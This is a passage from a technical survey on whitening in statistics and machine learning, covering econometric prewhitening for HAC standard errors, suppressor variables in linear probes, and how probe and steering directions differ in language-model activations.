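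That is an advantage only if the differences between retrained networks are unimportant, and sometimes they matter. The BERT models in the third row of Ding and colleagues' table differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the harder sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Projection-weighted CCA tracked those differences better than CKA did. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the dominant component in their image classifiers during training without making the networks less accurate on new images, so a direction with most of the variance may be unnecessary.

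The better choice depends on what will use the activations. CCA is the closer match for an unpenalized linear probe with plenty of data. CKA or a partly whitened measure is more informative about ridge probes, nearest-neighbor classifiers and short training runs, which all favor high-variance directions. Some papers report both kinds. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026), for example, compares the vision systems of self-driving cars using linear CKA and CCA on whitened components that cover 99% of the variance. If CKA is high and CCA is low even with many more inputs than units, the networks probably share their strong directions and differ in the weak ones. A probe for a property in a weak direction may then work on one network and fail on the other.

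## Prewhitening in econometrics

CCA and CKA give the same score if we shuffle the inputs, so they ignore any correlation between successive observations. That correlation is the main problem for econometricians, whose data are often a single series, such as quarterly unemployment, in which each value resembles the one before. Econometricians use prewhitening to filter out most of this correlation, mainly to get accurate standard errors, and then undo the filter.

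### Why the usual standard error is too small

The average of *n* independent observations with variance *c*₀ has a variance of *c*₀/*n*. Positively correlated observations partly repeat one another, which makes their average less certain. Xu and Hurvich (2021), in *A Unified Frequency Domain Cross-Validatory Approach to HAC Standard Error Estimation*, give the general formula

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=c_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{n}\Big)c_j$$

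where *c*ⱼ is the covariance between values *j* steps apart. In a long series, the right-hand side approaches the long-run variance, which is *c*₀ plus twice the sum of all the other covariances.

If each value equals ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise, values *j* steps apart have a correlation of ρʲ, and the long-run variance is *c*₀(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where *c*₀ is the variance of a single value. For ρ = 0.9, this is 19 times what it would be if the values were independent, and the standard error of the mean is about 4.4 times as large. The average of 1,900 such values is therefore only as precise as the average of 100 independent ones, which is called an effective sample size of 100. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the correlation contains the true mean only about 35% of the time.

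Measuring the same process more often barely increases the effective sample size. Taking twice as many measurements over the same period would raise the lag-one correlation to about 0.95. The factor that divides the sample size would then rise from 19 to 38, so the effective sample size would still be about 100.

Regression has the same problem with the series *V*ₜ, the regression's error at time *t* multiplied by the explanatory variables at that time. Econometricians call their solutions "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent" (HAC) estimators because these also allow the variance of the errors to change.

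We can't estimate the long-run variance by adding up all the sample covariances, because they sum to zero once we subtract the sample mean. The widely used Newey–West estimator gives distant lags less weight and ignores those beyond a cutoff. With ρ = 0.9 and a cutoff of ten lags, its weights give a factor of 7.8 instead of 19, even if we know every covariance exactly. A later cutoff reduces this bias but adds noise.

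Xu and Hurvich also explain the bias in terms of frequencies. The long-run variance is proportional to the strength of the series' slowest fluctuations, those at frequency zero. Kernel estimators such as Newey–West effectively average over nearby frequencies. A strongly autocorrelated series has a sharp peak at zero, so the average is too low.

### Filtering, estimating and undoing the filter

Andrews and Monahan (1990), in *An Improved Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator*, flattened the peak before estimating. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 1992, applied an idea that den Haan and Levin (2000), in *Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation with Data-Dependent VAR Prewhitening Order*, trace to Press and Tukey in 1956. In its usual form, the procedure has three steps:

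1. Fit a vector autoregression, *V*ₜ = *AV*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ, which predicts each vector from the one before.
2. Apply a kernel estimator to the residuals *e*ₜ, which are much less correlated over time, to get their long-run variance *S*ₑ.
3. Undo the filter, a step called recoloring, to get the long-run variance of the original series:

$$S_V=(I-A)^{-1}\,S_e\,(I-A)^{-T}$$

For a single series, recoloring divides by (1 − ρ)². A shock of size 1 adds 1 to the series now, ρ at the next step, ρ² after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − ρ). The long-run variance is the residual variance times the square of this total. With a residual variance of 1 and ρ = 0.9, it is 100. This agrees with the earlier calculation, since the series has a variance of 5.26, and 19 times 5.26 is 100.

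The recoloring formula holds for any matrix *A* for which the inverse exists, even if the autoregression is the wrong model. *Prewhitened Long-Run Variance Estimation Robust to Nonstationarity* (Casini and Perron, 2021) describes the autoregression as only a tool to "soak up" some of the dependence. The kernel estimator has to account for the rest, and its bias falls if the residuals have a flatter spectrum near frequency zero than the original series.

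In Andrews and Monahan's simulations, prewhitening greatly reduced bias and made confidence intervals more accurate, but it increased the variance and mean squared error of the estimates. They consider the tradeoff worthwhile because researchers usually care most about whether their intervals and tests are reliable.

Prewhitened tests can still be very unreliable. In *Prewhitening Bias in HAC Estimation*, Sul, Phillips and Choi (2005) generated pairs of unrelated series, each with a lag-one correlation of 0.95, and tested for a relationship at the 5% level. A correct test would find a relationship in 5% of the pairs, while a test that ignored autocorrelation would do so in about 66% in large samples. The table shows how often three HAC methods found a relationship.

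| Observations | Newey–West | Prewhitened | Prewhitened with bias correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40.7% | 27.3% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 23.0% | 11.9% |
| 300 | 25.2% | 14.8% | 8.4% |

### Small errors near one

The bias correction in the last column addresses recoloring's sensitivity to errors in the estimate of ρ. With a residual variance of 1, estimates of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give long-run variances of about 44, 100 and 400. If the true value is 0.90, an estimate of 0.85 makes the standard error a third too small, and an estimate of 0.95 doubles it.

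Sul and colleagues explain that least squares tends to underestimate ρ, by about (1 + 3ρ)/*n* on average when the mean also has to be estimated. With 100 observations and ρ = 0.9, this bias is only 0.037, but an estimate of 0.863 gives a long-run variance of 53 instead of 100. By their approximation, the average estimate of the long-run variance is only 19% too low, because a few estimates of ρ close to 1 give very large variances that raise the average.

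Part of the bias arises because the sample mean includes later values of the series, so Sul and colleagues subtract the mean of only the earlier values. In the version shown in the table, they also estimate ρ using the sign of the previous value instead of its size.

Estimates very close to 1 require a different safeguard, since an estimate of 0.999 would multiply the residual variance by a million. The usual rule replaces any estimate above 0.97 with 0.97, which limits the factor to about 1,100. For *n* observations, Sul and colleagues propose a cap of 1 − 1/√*n*, which limits the factor to *n*. With 100 observations, the cap is 0.9.

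They compared the two caps in a test, at the 5% significance level, of whether a series keeps returning to a fixed level. On 100 observations of a series that mostly wandered at random, the test detected the wandering in 5% of samples with the old cap and 57% with the new one. But when the series did return to a fixed level and had a lag-one correlation of 0.95, the new cap increased false alarms from 0.2% of samples to 12.4%.

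With several series, the usual cap can do harm even when nothing is close to 1. Li and Hurvich (2025), in *Automatic Order, Bandwidth Selection and Flaws of Eigen Adjustment in HAC Estimation*, point out that it limits the singular values of *A*, although the eigenvalues determine whether shocks die out. One of their examples is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.25, so shocks fade quickly and recoloring is safe. But the largest singular value is 1.14, so the rule changes the matrix anyway. The matrix has an entry of 1 because the explanatory variable has a nonzero mean. Earlier simulations mostly used variables with a mean of zero, for which this entry is zero.

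In simulated series with 500 observations and a lag-one correlation of 0.9, the rule changed the estimated matrix in 96.5% of samples. The changes averaged 61% of the total size of the entries. Li and Hurvich also regressed US unemployment on the logarithm of GDP per person, using 202 quarters of data. The estimated matrix had a largest eigenvalue of 0.88 and a largest singular value of 44.3. The cap made the standard errors about 63% larger, and neither coefficient was statistically significant. With a kernel estimator and no prewhitening, both were significant at the 0.1% level, though such estimators tend to make standard errors too small.

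Dropping the cap can be worse. In another simulation, Li and Hurvich drew 1,000 samples of 200 observations with a lag-one correlation of 0.95. Without a cap, one sample had an eigenvalue of 1.0003 and produced an enormous estimate. The variance of the estimates across samples was 4.2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 4.5 million with the cap. The variance fell to 218 when they fitted the autoregression with the Burg method, which needs no cap because it always gives eigenvalues below 1.

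### How many past values the filter needs

Andrews and Monahan's simulations used only the previous value to predict the next, and most later researchers did the same. That can leave much of the correlation in place. Suppose each value equals 0.45 times the previous one, plus 0.45 times the one before that, plus noise with variance 1. The true long-run variance is again 100. A one-lag filter has a coefficient of 0.82 and leaves residuals with variance 1.25. If we treat these residuals as uncorrelated and recolor, our estimate of the long-run variance is 38. A nominal 90% confidence interval would then contain the true mean only about 69% of the time.

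Den Haan and Levin found similar errors in simulations with 128 observations. When the true process depended on four past values and the filter used one, nominal 90% intervals contained the true mean 70% of the time. They consider such a process plausible for quarterly data.

The kernel estimator in the second step should correct for the autocorrelation that the filter misses, but it often didn't. In one case where the true process had two lags and the filter had one, using the kernel lowered coverage from 78.1% to 76.0%. The residuals were negatively correlated at lag one and positively correlated at longer lags. The automatic rule for choosing the cutoff depended mainly on the first lag, so the estimator included the negative correlation and gave little weight to the positive ones.

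Den Haan and Levin recommend choosing the number of lags from the data, with a criterion that balances fit against complexity. They found that a filter slightly longer than necessary did little harm, and that the kernel step then added almost nothing.

With short series, however, the number of lags can determine whether a result is significant. Li and Hurvich used 50 annual observations to test whether changes in the British exchange rate matched differences in inflation. The standard error was about three times as large with one lag as with 12. The results differed significantly from the predicted match when the test used 11 or 12 lags, but not when it used one, two or three.

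### Changing series and worst cases

Recoloring assumes that one filter suits the whole series. Casini and Perron show that if the series' behavior changes over time, the estimated coefficient is biased towards 1 and recoloring becomes unstable. For example, suppose a series is independent noise with variance 1, and its mean jumps from 0 to 4 halfway through. Values in the same half resemble each other, so the fitted coefficient is about 0.8. Recoloring then gives a long-run variance of about 45, although it is 1 within each half. A test for a change in the mean could miss the jump because the jump inflates the standard error.

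Casini and Perron divide the series into blocks, then fit the filter and undo it separately in each block. They also propose a test for where the series' behavior changes, which helps choose the blocks. Shorter blocks adapt better to change but leave fewer observations for estimating each filter.

Prewhitened tests can also be unreliable when the series behaves the same way throughout. In *Finite Sample Properties of Tests Based on Prewhitened Nonparametric Covariance Estimators*, Preinerstorfer (2014) studied how badly these tests can perform across all the correlation patterns a series might have, including lag-one correlations arbitrarily close to 1. For almost every choice of explanatory variables, a prewhitened test has at least one of three defects: its false-positive rate can get arbitrarily close to 100%, its worst false-positive rate is at least 50%, or its chance of detecting a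 real effect can fall to zero.

These results concern a fixed number of observations and allow correlations so strong that the series hardly moves during the sample, so they don't imply that the tests fail at moderate correlations. Adding artificial explanatory variables to the regression often solves the problem, but not for hypotheses about the intercept, such as a test of the mean of a single series. In that test, a nearly constant series with a true mean of zero can look just like one that varies around some other level.

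### Unrelated series that look related

Prewhitening also helps to determine whether two series are related, and at what delay. Li and Hurvich show that if two normally distributed series are independent and have mean zero, the covariance of their product at any lag is the product of their covariances at that lag. It follows that the sample correlation between them has a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho_x\rho_y}{1-\rho_x\rho_y}$$

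if their lag-one correlations are ρₓ and ρ_y and each correlation fades geometrically. If both are 0.9, this is 9.5 times the variance for independent observations. With 100 observations, the sample correlation then has a standard error of about 0.31 instead of 0.10. The usual 5% test would find a "significant" correlation between the unrelated series more than half the time.

Whitening only one of the series reduces the factor to 1, because ρₓρ_y is then zero. In practice, analysts often fit a filter to one series and apply it to both, which preserves any linear relationship between them. If *y* is a weighted sum of past values of *x* plus noise, the filtered *y* is the same weighted sum of past values of the filtered *x*, plus filtered noise.

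The filter also makes the delay easier to identify. Suppose *y* repeats *x* one step later, and *x* has a lag-one correlation of 0.9. The correlation between them is 1 at a delay of one step, but it is still 0.9 at zero or two steps and 0.66 at five. After filtering, it is 1 at one step and zero at every other delay. Analysts don't need to recolor here because they want the delay and the weights, and the filter leaves both unchanged.

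Filtering can make a real relationship between two series harder to detect if the measurements are noisy. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous value reduces a constant level to a tenth of its size and nearly doubles a fluctuation that changes sign at every step. If the two series share only slow movements and each contains fast measurement noise, the filter weakens the shared movements and amplifies the noise. Whitening images causes a similar problem when it amplifies weak, noisy directions.

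### What carries over to activations

None of these econometrics papers discusses neural networks, so the comparison with activations is an inference from the mathematics. Filtering a series over time is closely related to whitening across coordinates. The Cholesky whitening in the first section subtracted 0.8 times the second unit's activation from the first unit's, then divided the result by 0.6. Prewhitening a series whose lag-one correlation is 0.8 uses the same subtraction, with the present value in place of the first unit and the previous value in place of the second, but omits the division.

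Econometricians later undo the filter because they want the variance of the original series. Researchers who whiten activations before a nearest-neighbor search or a ridge probe usually leave the whitening in place, because they want to change distances or the effect of the penalty. Sarawatula and Klindt's sparse autoencoders are an exception.

Prewhitening and activation whitening can both magnify estimation errors. This happens in prewhitening when researchers undo a filter with a coefficient near 1, and in activation whitening when they apply the transform to directions with very little estimated variance. The 0.97 cap therefore has a rough counterpart in methods such as shrinkage, which adjust the estimated eigenvalues before inverting them.

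Whitening the coordinates leaves neighboring tokens correlated, so it doesn't change the effective sample size for an average score. The same correlation also makes the whitening matrix less accurate. For normally distributed activations with a lag-one correlation of 0.9, the squared deviations used to estimate a variance have a lag-one correlation of 0.81, so the variance of that estimate is 9.5 times as large as with independent tokens. An estimate of the variance along a direction from 10,000 consecutive tokens would then be about as precise as one from 1,050 independent tokens.

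Correlation within a text may also extend much further than a short filter can capture. Suppose a probe's scores for any two tokens in the same text have a correlation of 0.1, however far apart the tokens are, perhaps because the texts have different topics. With 200 tokens per text, the variance of the average score is 20.9 times what it would be if the scores were independent. A one-lag filter fitted to all the texts would have a coefficient of only 0.1, and the variance factor calculated from it would be 1.2. With 100 texts, the 20,000 tokens have an effective sample size of about 960.

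Researchers who have many independent texts can avoid this problem without a filter by averaging the scores within each text and calculating the standard error from the differences between those averages. This works for any pattern of correlation within a text. Econometricians often can't do this, because a country has only one history of unemployment. Researchers should also keep all the tokens of a text on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe can score well on test tokens because it was trained on other tokens from the same texts.

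Filtering the activations over time and leaving the filter in place would change what a probe can easily read. For example, a probe for hostility might depend on a text's general tone, which may persist from the first token to the last. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous activation from each activation would shrink that constant part to a tenth of its size.

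## Which direction a probe finds in correlated activations

Prewhitening subtracts from each value the part that the previous value predicts. A linear probe can do a similar subtraction between units. If one unit's activation contains a property plus some noise, and another's contains the same noise without the property, the best probe subtracts the second activation from the first. Its weights then point in a different direction from the difference between the classes, which can mislead researchers who use a probe's weights to explain a network or change its behavior.

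### A unit that only cancels noise

Suppose a layer has two units and the inputs are true and false statements in equal numbers. The average activations are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Within each class, the activations are normally distributed with covariance

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Activations like these arise if another feature of the text, such as its formality, adds the same amount to both units, and each unit also has its own noise. The shared amount has a variance of 1, and each unit's noise has a variance of 0.1. The second unit has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't separate them by itself.

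The mean-difference direction is (1, 0), so projecting onto it gives the first unit's activation. That activation has a standard deviation of 1.05 within each class, so each class average is 0.95 standard deviations from the midpoint, and a threshold at zero classifies 83% of statements correctly.

The covariance-corrected direction is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.21}\begin{pmatrix}1.1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

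With weights (1.1, −1), the average scores are 1.1 and −1.1. Formality largely cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.48, so the averages are now 2.29 standard deviations from the midpoint and the probe classifies 99% of statements correctly. No other linear probe does better on these two classes. The probe gives the second unit almost as much weight as the first, although the second unit alone carries no information about truth. Statisticians call such a unit a suppressor variable.

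### From weights back to patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two goals. Communicating with a patient through brain signals requires an accurate classifier, but a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where the activity originates, and the classifier may have large weights at other locations.

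Their correction multiplies the weights *w* by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$a=\Sigma_x w$$

Each entry of the resulting activation pattern *a* is the covariance between one unit and the classifier's score. In the example, computing the covariance matrix over both classes together changes its first entry from 1.1 to 2.1, because the difference between the classes adds to the first unit's variance. Multiplying (1.1, −1) by this matrix gives (1.31, 0), and by the within-class matrix gives (0.21, 0). Both point along (1, 0), the direction in which the classes differ.

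Brain researchers still use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) illustrates it with an extreme case in which one brain connection equals a behavior minus noise and another equals that noise. Their sum predicts the behavior perfectly, so both have a weight of 1, but only the first covaries with the prediction.

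A pattern shows what varies with the classifier's score, which may not be the property the researcher has in mind. In the two-unit example, a probe with weights (0, 1) uses only the second unit and performs no better than chance, yet its pattern, (1, 1.1), seems to involve both units. A pattern is therefore informative about a property only to the extent that the probe predicts that property accurately.

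Researchers who have labels can also compute the mean difference directly, or they can shuffle each unit's activations separately among the examples of each class and then fit a probe. Shuffling preserves the class averages but removes the correlations between units, so the probe has no shared noise to cancel. In the example, it would put all its weight on the first unit. In general, the probe's direction matches the mean-difference direction only if all units have the same variance within classes, because the probe still gives less weight to noisier units.

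### Whitening does not remove the problem

Correlations cause the misleading weights, so whitening the inputs might prevent them. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* with 16 attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a network's output. They trained small networks to classify 8 × 8 pixel images by the four-pixel shapes in them. The backgrounds were smoothed noise, so pixels outside a shape were correlated with pixels inside it, and the networks could use the outside pixels to cancel noise. A correct explanation would credit only the pixels of the shapes.

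The researchers compared five transforms. On average, ZCA whitening and two close variants made the explanations nearly as accurate as they were with uncorrelated backgrounds. Cholesky whitening helped less, and so did partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part the other pixels don't predict. The benefit also varied between attribution methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening doesn't fundamentally prevent these methods from assigning importance to noise-canceling variables.

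They also analyzed a two-variable problem of the same form as the example above. After four of the five transforms, the best linear classifier still had a nonzero weight on the second variable. Only partial regression reduced it to zero. The example shows why. After ZCA whitening with the covariance of all the activations, the best probe's weights are proportional to (0.84, −0.37). But the new second coordinate is 1.21 times the second unit minus 0.37 times the first, so it contains information about truth. The weight is correct for this new coordinate and is misleading only if read as a weight on the second unit.

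The result of Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the variables, and Clark and colleagues tried only one order. The order used in the first section leaves the *second* unit unchanged, and the second coordinate then gets a weight of exactly zero. But we would need to know in advance which unit only cancels noise to choose this order.

In partial regression, the first coordinate is the first unit minus 0.91 times the second. This is already the best probe, so the second coordinate gets no weight. The second unit still affects every prediction through the first coordinate.

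### The mass-mean probe

Researchers also use directions to change a language model's behavior. This is called steering, and it means adding a direction to the activations while the model processes text. The covariance-corrected direction can have unintended effects here. In the example, truth shifts activations along (1, 0) and formality shifts them along (1, 1). Since

$$(1.1,-1)=2.1\,(1,0)-1\,(1,1)$$

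adding the probe's weights to an activation vector makes the statement look more true but also less formal.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this situation in a study of Llama 2 models. They supposed that truth has one direction and some other feature has a direction that isn't at right angles to it. Logistic regression then tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. As an alternative, they proposed the mass-mean probe, which has two forms:

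$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot x),\qquad p_{\text{iid}}(x)=\sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

Here θ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Marks and Tegmark used the corrected form on new examples from the training dataset and the uncorrected form on other datasets, where the correlations may differ. They prove that for normally distributed classes with equal covariance, the corrected form gives the same direction that logistic regression finds with unlimited data.

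They also interpret the correction as whitening. With *W* = Σ^(−1/2),

$$\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x=(W\theta)\cdot(Wx)$$

so the corrected probe whitens both the activations and the mean difference, then projects one onto the other. In the example, whitening moves the class averages to (1.93, −1.24) and (−1.93, 1.24). Each is 2.29 from the origin, and the variance within a class is 1 in every direction. The plain mean difference is then the best direction, as with the white features in the section on self-supervised learning.

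Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and tested them on other topics. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model. Whichever method they used, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words in the two larger models.

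The directions differed more when used for steering. The researchers shifted the activations for statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's judgment moved, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete reversal). With directions trained on statements about cities and their negations, the scores for the 13-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| Direction | False statements judged true | True statements judged false |
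| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across both larger models and all the training sets of true and false statements. A direction's accuracy as a truth probe predicted these effects poorly. A direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text was worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, but it still moved judgments by 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. However, likelihood and truth were almost perfectly correlated on the Spanish statements.

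Part of the mean difference's advantage may come from its longer shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that it moved the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. In the example, this requires a shift of (2, 0) along the mean difference but only (1.10, −1.00) along the covariance-corrected direction, which is 26% shorter. Under this rule, no other direction gets a longer shift than the mean difference. A fair comparison has to control for how strongly each direction disturbs the model.

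Both directions are useful for erasing a property. LEACE, a method introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, changes activations so that no linear probe can recover the property. Feucht explains that it whitens them before projecting in order to move them as little as possible. In the example, LEACE replaces (*x*₁, *x*₂) with

$$(x_1,x_2)-(x_1-0.91\,x_2)\,(1,0)=(0.91\,x_2,\;x_2)$$

It uses the covariance-corrected direction to measure how much to remove, then removes that amount along the mean difference. Both classes then average (0, 0). Setting the first unit to zero would also erase the property, but the average squared change would be 2.10 instead of 1.19.

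### Comparing probing and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions and controlled for the disturbance each one causes. Their directions have the form

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the mean difference. When λ is small, this is the covariance-corrected direction, and as λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 1.1 in the example. The table shows how the directions change in the example.

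| λ | Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Change in formality per unit of change in truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1.1, −1) | 99% | −0.48 |
| τ | (2.2, −1) | 94% | −0.31 |
| 10τ | (12.1, −1) | 85% | −0.08 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 83% | 0 |

The best probe here has λ = 0 because we know the covariance exactly. In a real layer, λ also compensates for estimation error. Sadeghi and Becker estimated matrices with thousands of rows from 1,000 reviews or 2,944 answers, so the matrices had no inverse without λ. Adding λ is a form of shrinkage.

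The experiments used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), at a layer a little before the middle of each model. The two concepts were truthfulness, with labeled answers from the TruthfulQA dataset, and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. Sadeghi and Becker measured probing by AUC on held-out examples. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how much steering shifted the model toward positive words.

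Pushing harder along any direction increases its effect. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token predictions after 200 unrelated sentences.

Probing worked best with λ between 0.3τ and 3τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table's last two columns give the steering effect as a fraction of the mean difference's. The "best intermediate direction" is the one that steered best on one set of held-out examples, tested on another set. The figure before each arrow comes from the main experiment, and the figure after it comes from a control described below.

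| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of best intermediate direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
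| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

In the main experiment, directions that were excellent for probing steered weakly for truthfulness. For sentiment, they seemed to steer almost as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions steered 27–56% better. But the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the unfinished sentence. When a control used the same texts for probing and steering, most of this apparent exception disappeared, although an intermediate direction still steered 31% better in Qwen.

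The control had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect. Steering still worked best at a larger λ than probing did, as in every other combination. The experiments therefore support using a direction closer to the mean difference for steering than for probing, but not always the mean difference itself.

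The pattern also held in 59 of 60 combinations when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. They also tried rotating activations toward a direction instead of adding it. The side effect of rotation was large enough to compare in only four of the six combinations, and the pattern held in all four.

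### Why good probes can steer weakly

Sadeghi and Becker tested the simple explanation that behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. At the probing end of the range, directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects allowed a push along them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which wasn't enough to make up for their low similarity. The steering curves predicted by this explanation correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted effect sizes matched less well, particularly in Gemma, so other parts of the push probably matter too.

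A direction can also steer well even if it is a poor probe. Gemma's mean difference had an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, where 0.5 is chance, but steering along it clearly changed the model's behavior. This is possible when activations within each class vary widely along the mean difference. If the variance of formality in the two-unit example were 31 instead of 1, the mean difference would also have an AUC of 0.60, but the covariance-corrected direction would still classify 99% of statements correctly.

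Good separation along the mean difference may still predict how *reliably* steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that steering worked more consistently for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker, by contrast, measured average effects, which can be large even if steering fails on many individual inputs.

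The contrast between probing and steering was weaker for their third concept. They steered the models toward answering "I don't know" to trivia questions and counted how many uncertain wrong answers became abstentions. In Llama, steering along the probe direction raised abstentions by 32 percentage points, and steering along the mean difference raised them by 44. The increases were 28 and 30 points in Qwen, and 18 points for both directions in Gemma. The probes for this concept used λ between 3τ and 32τ, closer to the range that had worked for steering. Sadeghi and Becker recommend checking how well a probe direction steers before reusing it.

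### Converting directions between coordinate systems

Probes and steering directions must also be converted differently when the coordinates change. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of different models, using text unrelated to the concepts. If the matrix *M* maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering direction *v* in A becomes *Mv* in B, because it is a displacement. A probe computes a score from activations, so they converted it with the transpose of the map from B back to A.

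For truthfulness and sentiment, the converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. Converted mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept of its AUC in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison may favor the probes, because an AUC near 1 changes little even when a probe gets noticeably worse. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured how many standard deviations apart the probe placed the classes, the probe kept a larger share than the mean difference in only 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral texts, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

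The same distinction applies to whitening within one model. In whitened coordinates, the covariance-corrected probe and the mean difference are the same vector, which is (1.93, −1.24) in the two-unit example. Multiplying this vector by *W*ᵀ gives a probe for the original activations, proportional to (1.1, −1), while multiplying it by *W*⁻¹ gives the steering vector (1, 0). A researcher who finds a direction in whitened activations therefore has to decide whether to use it for probing or steering before converting it back.

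## Whitening activations to reduce a probe's reliance on spurious correlations

A probe trained to detect one property can rely on another that often occurs with it. If waterbirds in the training photographs nearly always appear in front of water, a probe can classify most of them by their backgrounds, but it will then fail on a duck standing in a field. Researchers call a correlation spurious when it holds in the training data but not in the data the model encounters later.

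In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary probes are biased toward spurious features that have high variance, and that whitening the activations removes this bias. Their method needs no labels for the spurious feature, and the researcher doesn't have to know that one exists.

### The discount on high-variance directions

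When one weighted sum of activations separates two classes perfectly, many others usually do too. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. With labels *y* of +1 and −1 and centered activations, it solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i$$

The gap on each side of the boundary is 1/‖*w*‖, so the smallest weights give the widest gap. On separable data, logistic regression probes approach the classifier with the widest gap, either when the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero or when gradient descent runs for a long time without a penalty.

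PCA whitening reveals which directions the classifier favors. Along an eigenvector *u*ₖ with variance λₖ, the whitened coordinate is *z*ₖ = *u*ₖ·*x*/√λₖ. The weight that goes with it is *v*ₖ = √λₖ *u*ₖ·*w*. The factors of √λₖ cancel in the score, so *w·x* = *v·z*, but they don't cancel in the squared length of the weights:

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Every whitened coordinate has a variance of 1, so *v*ₖ measures how much direction *k* contributes to the score. In the two-unit layer, a contribution of 1 along the strong direction, where the variance is 1.8, adds 0.56 to the sum the classifier minimizes. Along the weak direction, where the variance is 0.2, the same contribution adds 5. High-variance directions therefore get a smaller penalty, here by a factor of nine. A classifier fitted to whitened activations minimizes the sum of *v*ₖ² instead, so a contribution of 1 adds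 1 in either direction.

Logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on squared weights also favors high-variance features. Holstege and colleagues call this preference a simplicity bias, because gradient descent learns high-variance features fastest.

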